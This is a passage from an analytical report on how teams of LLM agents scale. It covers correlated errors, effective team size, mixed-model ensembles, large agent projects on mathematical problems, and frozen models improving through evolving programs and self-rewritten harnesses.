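The correlation might fall as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, allow for this by setting

ρ = c · N^(−β),

where c and β depend on the model, the task and the way the agents communicate. If β is 0, the correlation stays constant and the team has a hard ceiling of 1/c. If β lies between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c, but ever more slowly. With β at 0.25, doubling it takes 16 times as many agents. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

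The law is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who published measurements in 1913 showing that each person pulls less hard on a rope as more people join. The comparison is loose, because people in such groups lose effort and coordination, while the agents lose independence. The agents also lost more, since the same formula gives correlations of 0.56 to 0.85 for debating agents, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 for three studies of human groups.

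Bertalanič and Fortuna ran most of their tests on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plus one with 32 billion. The tasks were two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with numerical answers. Teams had up to 30 agents. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read all the other agents' answers before revising. In the second condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third, it read other agents' answers to unrelated problems, to control for the effect of having more text to read.

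For the main model, nine of the 12 combinations of task and condition had a hard ceiling. The other three, all on GSM-Hard without debate, had a β of about 0.25. None of the 12 reached proportional growth. When fitted to teams of two, three and five, the law predicted the effective size of teams of seven to 30 with an average error of 5.5%.

### Thirty agents on a maths problem

For debate on GSM-Hard, the fitted values are c = 0.57 and β = 0.014. With 30 agents, ρ is then 0.54, and

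N_eff = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8,

which matches the measurement. For agents that revised alone, c = 0.34 and β = 0.25 give a correlation of 0.14 and an effective size of 5.8, close to the measured 6.1. The agents that read irrelevant text came out at 6.4.

These figures count how many different answers a team gives, weighted by how common each answer is. A wrong answer counts as much as a right one, so the figures don't show that debate wastes two thirds of a team. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether agents were right on the same problems, and found a hard ceiling in every condition. By that measure, 30 agents counted for about 1.1 after debate and 1.4 after revising alone. The teams were almost equally accurate, at 26.4% and 28.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra variety without debate consisted of different wrong numbers.

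Both kinds of team did far better than the 10% that agents scored before revising. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so agents could not use their own reasoning until they revised, which probably explains much of the gain. Reading other agents' answers produced no measurable further improvement.

Debate made agreement a poor sign of correctness. Teams of 30 agreed unanimously after debate on 76% of the GPQA science questions, and they were unanimous and wrong on 48% of all questions.

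### What this says about frontier agents

These experiments don't establish how large teams of current agents behave. The agents had no tools or separate roles, wrote short answers, and read at most 120 tokens from each of the other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test any frontier model in a team.

They expect stronger models to have lower ceilings, and in their data c rose from 0.57 to 0.77 on GSM-Hard when the model grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. A small reasoning model that answered 87% of one set of questions correctly had an effective team size of only 1.02 after debate. But agents that are nearly always right will also nearly always agree, so a low count of different answers isn't necessarily a fault. Tools could raise the ceiling, because an agent that runs a program or searches an archive gets information that is not in its weights, and two agents that look in different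 places have different evidence.

Longer projects give mixed results. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, whose own weights stayed fixed, spend 104 hours training a small language model. Within the first hour, all four were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples. They later tried alternatives but dropped them because they scored lower. The agents still produced a model slightly better than the developer's own version, but Zhou and colleagues say the clearest limit they observed was the number of different ideas the agents tried.

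*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Eight independent runs of one model on the same research task settled into different approaches, and their best scores ranged from 68 to 100. More compute did not close the gaps, because some runs kept refining a weak approach. Copies can therefore diverge on long, open-ended work, where an early choice shapes everything after it. Unlike the agents in *Athanor*, these runs could not read one another's work, which may explain why they stayed different, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

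### When shared mistakes matter

How much correlation hurts a team depends on how its members' contributions combine. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks this way in 1972. In an additive task, the contributions add up, as when people collect ideas. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors may cancel. In a disjunctive task, only one member has to succeed, provided the group recognises the success. In a conjunctive task, everyone has to succeed. In a discretionary task, the group decides how to combine the contributions.

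Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, applied this classification to teams of up to 30 agents, using 13 open models with at most 20 billion parameters. For the compensatory case they used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. If b is a model's average error on a question and σ² the variance of its answers around that average, then the expected squared error of a team's average is

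b² + σ²/N.

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. On these problems b² made up about 87% of the total, so even infinitely many agents could have removed only about 13% of the squared error. Going from one agent to 30 raised the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference answer from 31.6% to 33.4%. Some of the reference answers were clearly wrong (one put the number of a person's ancestors at 2 × 10⁹⁰), but removing the suspect questions did not change the pattern.

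The same teams had far more to gain on the disjunctive tasks, which were sets of maths, science and knowledge questions. Going from one agent to 30 raised the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly from 34% to 54% on school mathematics and from 52% to 68% on difficult knowledge questions. But when the teams chose answers by majority vote, accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points between two agents and 30.

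The correlation on these tasks averaged 0.78, which would make a team of any size worth 1.3 votes. Yet extra agents kept finding right answers, because correlation and the chance of a single success measure different things. Suppose that a model gives a right answer with probability p, which varies from question to question and has an average of p̄. The correlation between instances is then

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

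The correlation between copies is high when the model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. More attempts can still turn up rare right answers that a vote would discard. Effective team size therefore measures how much a vote or an average can be trusted, but it does not limit a search in which a verifier can recognise those rare answers.

Shared mistakes can be an advantage when a task requires every agent to succeed. If ten agents each succeed 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will succeed 35% of the time. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten will succeed 90% of the time.

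### Mixing different models

A freeze would leave many models from different companies in use, but combining them would help less than their number suggests because they share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even those built by different companies, so the best models to combine may be among the least independent.

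Mixing models from different families raises the effective team size modestly. When Bertalanič and Fortuna built debating teams from three model families, the fitted ceiling on effective team size rose from 1.7 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard, and from 1.2 to between 1.8 and 1.9 on the two multiple-choice tasks. Mixed teams of 30 measured below those ceilings, at 2.25 on GSM-Hard, compared with 1.79 for single-model teams, and at most 1.34 on the other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes when judging how sentences relate to each other. At the measured correlation of 0.39, no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6 independent votes.

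A team of different models usually beats its average member, but a vote among them often does worse than the best member alone. Besides Kohli's test, the table includes two others: a vote among 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), and the strongest group of five that Fortuna and Bertalanič could assemble.

| Task | Models voting | Best single model (%) | Majority vote (%) |
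|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (first set) | 9 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (second set) | 9 | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| Which explanation is more plausible | 9 | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5 | 84.3 |
| Mathematics, science and general knowledge | 5 | 86.8 | 83.2 |

At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the law questions, though some of those answers were lucky guesses because the questions were multiple choice. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models it tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the average correlation between models would predict.

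Mixing different models works best where they are about equally good or where their errors can cancel. Chen found that a varied group beat repeated samples from one model when the quality was the same. On the Fermi problems, averaging the answers of five small models from different developers gave an error 26% lower than the average member's, and lower than the best member's. Mixing has less room to help in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people would be worth about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters.

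### Assigning different approaches

Another remedy is to give each copy its own role or starting idea, but the evidence for this is weaker. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, gave up to eight copies of a model different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise. These profiles changed the teams' scores, but performance still rose and then fell as teams grew. In its August study of agents making games, Anthropic tried assigning specialist roles and appointing one agent chief executive. Neither made much difference, and the games were bad in every version.

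*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested different starting ideas in teams of five agents looking for ways to make a small model resist harmful requests. In some teams, all five agents began with the same human idea, and in others each agent began with a different one. The researchers sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured how evenly the teams used them. Teams with five ideas began with the equivalent of 3.7 equally used families, compared with 2.8 for teams with one. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals, and by the second half of the run every kind of team was down to about 1.3. The agents may have been right to converge if one family worked best, but starting with more ideas did not improve the results.

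This suggests that a harness has to keep enforcing differences throughout the search, as Park and colleagues do with numbered slots when an agent claims a new approach. Sampling more randomly is not enough when the answers are put to a vote. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the randomness of one model's answers, more questions had at least one right answer, but the majority vote was no more accurate, because the additional answers were mostly different mistakes.

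### Limiting what agents read

If conformity comes from reading, agents could read less. Bertalanič and Fortuna give a simple model of the effect. Let a₀ be the share of pairs that agree at the start, k the number of colleagues that each agent reads per round, r the number of rounds, and q the chance that reading one colleague with the majority answer converts an agent. The share that agrees at the end is then roughly

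a = 1 − (1 − a₀)(1 − q)^(k·r).

With a₀ at 51% and q at 1.5%, close to the paper's estimate for teams of 30, agreement reaches about 80% after two rounds in which each member reads all 29 colleagues. If each member reads only one colleague per round, it reaches 52%. Agreement depends on k and r only through their product, the number of colleagues read per round times the number of rounds, so a team that reads fewer colleagues per round can reach nearly the same agreement over more rounds.

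Having agents read fewer of each other's outputs preserves variety, but the experiments do not show that it makes the team's final vote more accurate. It mainly saves compute. On school mathematics, revising improved accuracy by 26.5 percentage points when agents read one other agent's output and by 26.6 points when they read the outputs of 29 others.

Isolation would be harmful when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent a small part of a hidden flag and asked the team to name the country. When agents communicated in pairs, accuracy peaked at 16 agents. Larger teams agreed on a wrong answer less often, but they more often split into two camps, such as one for France and one for Peru. When every agent could see all the others' reports, better instructions on how to weigh them raised average accuracy from 54% to 81%,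 with no change in the model or the evidence. When communicating in pairs, agents did best with moderately strong encouragement to rely on each other, and stronger encouragement spread more of the wrong reports.

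## What the largest agent teams have done

The best-documented large teams of agents have worked on mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can verify whether they succeeded. It is much harder to tell how much the size of the teams helped, because these projects also used new models, built on existing human mathematics, and relied on people to choose what the agents worked on.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

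The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spins faster and faster.

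The effort began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had a new internal model, in training since 28 August, that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They assigned groups of agents running on this model to every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own group.

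The official Navier–Stokes problem can be resolved in four ways. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and versions C and D require a proof that it can break down. The researchers gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents, so some tried to prove what others tried to disprove. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked together on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and found a singularity that forms without any external force.

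The researchers had not expected this, and it persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and gave them the Euler result. At first they encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights, which they wrote into new prompts. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received one of these prompts. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

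People therefore decided which problem should get more compute and when the groups should share insights, while the agents produced the insights themselves. Keeping groups apart for a time is a sensible precaution, because agents tend to conform when they read each other's work. But OpenAI has not described a comparison group that received no outside insights, so it is unclear how much the exchange helped.

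The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. If the winning group of 10,000 agents had produced all of this, each agent would have written about 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 48,000 tokens. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours takes 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Software developer Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Noam Brown called the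 process "very expensive" but said the cost of running AI tends to fall.

The agents also built on a human strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing singularities from an infinite series of layers, each of which is a well-behaved solution of the equations. As Quanta Magazine explains, the combined layers produced a singularity, but only with a non-smooth external force, which the prize problem does not allow. OpenAI's agents completed the remaining step, which specialists had not managed, by building such a series with a smooth force. This is strong evidence that a large team of agents can finish a difficult research programme, but weaker evidence that it could have invented the programme, which critics of splitting problems among many agents doubt.

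### The dispute over concurrent work

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been following the same strategy using models from several companies, including OpenAI. Late on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement, they published a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress during the previous week and adopted their method. Bubeck denied this and said that OpenAI's model had solved its version of the Euler problem in a totally different way. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

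OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour that prompted its effort concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster has said he does not know whether OpenAI used their data. The company recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an external force, and says it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the larger issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

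Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour mattered because it suggested that problems of this kind were within reach, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on one. Agents working through a long list of open problems would usually have no such hint.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the pair announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's in November.

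### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising the proof requires writing out every step in Lean, including the many that mathematicians consider too obvious to mention and the published results the proof relies on. Experts expected this to take years.

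Anthropic announced in September 2026 that agents had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The project tested long cooperation more than discovery, since the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, praised the achievement but thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

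The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the whole proof, linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and other agents could see which parts were ready to prove. Each statement and its proof had separate files, so agents could work in parallel without changing the same text. The new harness turned a failing team into a successful one, and the strictest reading of the freeze would rule out such a change.

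People contributed very little mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote the intermediate statements. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. The agents also corrected each other's plans. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that it depended on a theorem expected to take months. Some estimates were too high. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major part of the proof, and the agents finished it that evening.

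The agents built on Lean's main library of mathematics and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects on the theorem, one of them Buzzard's. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, and two independent programs checked it.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that tested whether agents could do this without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The table compares the two runs.

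| | First run (August 2026) | Second run (published November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Material supplied | The theorem in one line | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas |
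| Coordination | Prove2Me | A shared database and code repository |
| Human direction | Occasional comments on priorities | None during the run |

In the second run, one agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. The prompt told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect assignments, but left them to organise everything else. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

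Anthropic had to give each agent its own virtual machine because a shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs on a shared machine had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. Cheap inference would not remove this kind of limit unless ordinary computing also became cheap.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, but it is hard to tell from this how much the extra agents contributed. The second run used a newer model, and its 2 billion tokens do not include those used to produce the 47 lemmas, which came from the first run. The 59 intermediate statements may have helped even more, because they had already divided the theorem into stages, and finding a good division is much of the difficulty in any large formalisation. The second run is therefore better evidence that a thousand agents can organise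 their work once someone has supplied the main stages. The first run is better evidence that agents can break up a very large task themselves.

In a smaller project, Anthropic researchers used only three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which concerns writing odd numbers as the sum of three primes. Their agents also worked through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

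### Two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Before November 2026, the hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

Anthropic had tried it in August, when a staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to make a serious attempt, according to the company's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The run was a single conversation between a person and a coordinating agent, spread over 54 hours. The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It started other agents and gave each a written brief with a target, earlier reports to read and usually a forecast of the outcome.

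According to Anthropic, the briefs also required a control case, a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that would also prove the hypothesis for that function must contain a mistake. This let the agents reject bad ideas long before they had a proof that Lean could check. It didn't show which of the remaining ideas would work, and the attempt to prove the hypothesis failed. The agents did improve a long-standing lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis.

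On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm the next day that every step was valid. There was no formal paper at that point, and Alpöge said the proof took up more than 250,000 pages (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Grey Enlightenment (2026) considers this missing figure central to understanding how the proof was possible, in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*. Without that figure, or a count of the agents, we can't tell from the proof what a larger team adds.

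*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of his contribution. He had seen two quite different ideas combined in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. One of the surprising steps was Claude's suggestion to repeat a key transformation more times as the range of primes under study grows.

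Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician over months and that current AI could not have found it alone. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, similarly says that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

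Alpöge's account supports the view that his guidance mattered, but not Marcus's stronger claim that Claude could not have managed without it. To test that claim, someone would have to give the November model the problem without guidance and with comparable compute. The failed attempt in August doesn't test it, because that attempt lasted only 54 hours and came before some of the relevant mathematics existed. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins later, with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

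If human guidance was essential, a person's choice of direction may have done what a great deal of undirected searching could not. The supply of people who can give such guidance would then limit what frozen models could achieve, however many copies ran. If the guidance only saved time, cheap compute could replace it.

### Elliptic curves and brain cells

Progress has been slower in the search for elliptic curves of high rank, even though it has an almost perfect verifier. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of a certain form, such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in whole numbers or fractions from which the others can be built. Finding a curve of rank at least 30 is hard, but a mathematician can prove that a curve meets this bound by listing 30 independent solutions, which a computer can check.

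In August, Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in only days (Bischoff, *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*). The last human advance before that had taken 18 years (Spektrum, *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*). In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026).

The record still stood at 32 in late November. Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, so the record has risen by only four in 20 years. AI made the search much faster, but nobody has settled whether ranks have a limit. The search resembles repeated sampling on very hard problems, in that each further step may need many times more work than the last until someone finds a better way to search. Three steps in three months are too few to measure how fast the required work is growing.

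Agents that work on biology face a different delay because they have no checker like Lean. OpenAI's *Decoding Biological Intelligence*, an event about AI agents for studying the brain, featured a Scripps Research researcher and the chief executive of PerturbAI, which develops treatments. PerturbAI combines agents with in vivo Perturb-seq, a method that alters genes in the cells of a living animal and measures how the activity of other genes changes.

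Agents can search such data for genes that may cause a disease, but someone must then test each gene in experiments to find out whether it does. As with drug trials, the number of tests matters more than the number of agents.

### Larger teams or better models?

Most of these projects used a new model as well as a larger team. OpenAI's internal model had been in training for only four days when the Navier–Stokes effort began, and training continued throughout. Before the agents finished, OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version, a switch that would be impossible under a freeze. The run therefore shows what a large team can do while its model is still improving. Nobody has reported whether the first version would have found the proof with more time.

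OpenAI has also not reported a smaller team's attempt at the same problem with the same model and a comparable amount of compute. A single agent would have needed a century to use the same 880,000 agent-hours, but 1,000 agents could have done so in about 37 days. If they had also found the proof, the larger team's main contribution would have been speed. Their failure would suggest that running more agents at once let the model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't. The Euler result gives some reason to expect that the smaller team would have succeeded, because about 100 agents solved a famous problem in two days. But that was a different problem, and the agents working on Navier–Stokes had the Euler solution to help them.

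The successes also have to be compared with the number of problems attempted. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, which at the time included the Riemann hypothesis, and announced a solution to only one, Navier–Stokes. About 170 billion of its 300 billion output tokens went to other problems, including Euler. This is not a fair measure of how often such teams fail, because researchers moved agents away from the other problems after a promising result elsewhere. A company with nearly free compute could leave every team running, and the problems still unsolved after a year would be better evidence of a frozen model's limits than the one solved in 88 hours.

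## Improvement stored in notes, tools and programs

Agents running on a frozen model can still get better at their work over a year, because new instances can start from what earlier ones wrote down. When one of the agents formalising Fermat's Last Theorem proved a lemma, every later agent could use it without proving it again. Tests, instructions and programs can build up in the same way.

The process is a loop. Let S_t be everything the agents have stored after t rounds. The model reads S_t and proposes a changed version, S′. A verifier scores both, and in the simplest case

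S_(t+1) = S′ if score(S′) > score(S_t), and S_t otherwise.

The model stays the same, but each round starts from better material, whereas in repeated sampling every attempt starts from S_0. The loop stalls when the model can't propose anything better, or when the score no longer tracks what people want.

### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs a version of this loop on computer programs (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). A person provides a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve prompts a frozen Gemini model with a program from its database, a few other good programs as inspiration and all their scores. The model proposes an edit. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the edited program and adds it to the database, where later edits can build on it. The database also keeps a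 variety of programs that are not the best so far, since editing one of them may lead to a better program.

The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, takes 49. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because they can be split repeatedly into 4 × 4 grids of blocks and the method used at each level. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, there are five levels, and the new method uses about 10% fewer multiplications than the old one. One of the programs behind the matrix results came from 15 successive edits.

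AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 open problems in mathematics and beat it on about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much it helps to build on earlier programs by giving the model the same starting program every time, instead of the best programs so far. This version did markedly worse for the same compute on both problems they tried. So building on earlier results can beat independent attempts, at least where a computer can score every version. Results also fell when they used only a small model, which means the system still depends on the quality of its model.

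In many of the mathematical problems, the evolving program was itself a search method, which typically had 1,000 seconds to improve on the best construction found so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this helps because the model, which takes a lot of compute to run, only has to design the search. Ordinary computers can then run the search many times with little compute.

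Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses of the AlphaEvolve system beyond mathematics, in genetics, quantum computing and electricity grids. In the grid work, the system improved a neural network, raising the rate at which the network found workable solutions to a power-flow problem from 14% to over 88%. The company selected these successes and gives no count of failures.

Newer systems differ in how much they build around the model. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for $28, with one model call per round and no database. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the agent predicts why a change should help, then studies detailed results before making the next one. It reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 model calls, while FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, generated two million programs for one of its results, though with much weaker models.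 Like *The Little Scientist*, *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses long-running agents that design and run their own experiments. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can hold the search back when writing code is not the main difficulty, so its system researches the problem before coding.

More rounds do not always help. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search methods on five tasks with GPT-5 mini, running each 40 times for 200 rounds. On one task, the EvoX method found nothing better after round 60, while other searches were still improving after round 150. With a tenth of the budget, the best plan for the first task was four runs of 196 rounds with EvoX, but 36 runs of 22 rounds with the OpenEvolve method. Nobody yet knows how to predict the right split between more runs and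 longer ones. Very cheap compute would make the split less important, since people could afford many long runs, but it would not restart a search that has stopped finding improvements.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A harness is a program too, so an agent can apply the same loop to the software it runs in. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did this with a coding agent built on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent began with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier version of the agent as a parent. Another model, o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests an improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, and the system tests the copy on programming tasks.

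The system keeps every version that can still edit code, including bad ones. An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and already has n working offspring becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine offspring has a weight of 0.05, about the same as an agent that solves 20% and has no offspring. This matters because the path to the best agent twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents.

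On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. A run that kept only the latest working version reached 23%, and one in which the original agent made all the changes reached 39%. The full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while each of the others cost about $10,000, so the comparisons are imperfect. Part of the gain also came from more inference, because the evolved agent makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose between them. Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents cost more to run.

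On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the selected agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. One would expect such a drop after picking the best of many agents on a small sample. The table shows, in percent, how well the improvements carried over to other models and tasks.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
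|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
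| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains generalise across models, and on SWE-bench they clearly do. On Polyglot, however, the harness that more than doubled o3-mini's score added only about one point for either Claude model. Both already scored higher with the starting harness than o3-mini did with the evolved one, so the search had probably fixed problems that the Claude models didn't have.

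*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later refinement of the search, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) finds that stored memories, automatic checks and control loops carry over to other models much better than prompt wording does.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) tested much stronger models. Each model started with a 49-line harness. In each of five rounds, it worked on 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the full records and rewrote its harness. The scores below are average percentages on tasks the models had not seen during the search. The human-built harness is OpenAI's Codex for the GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Code for the GLM models.

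| Model | Starting harness | Harness it wrote | Human-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 |

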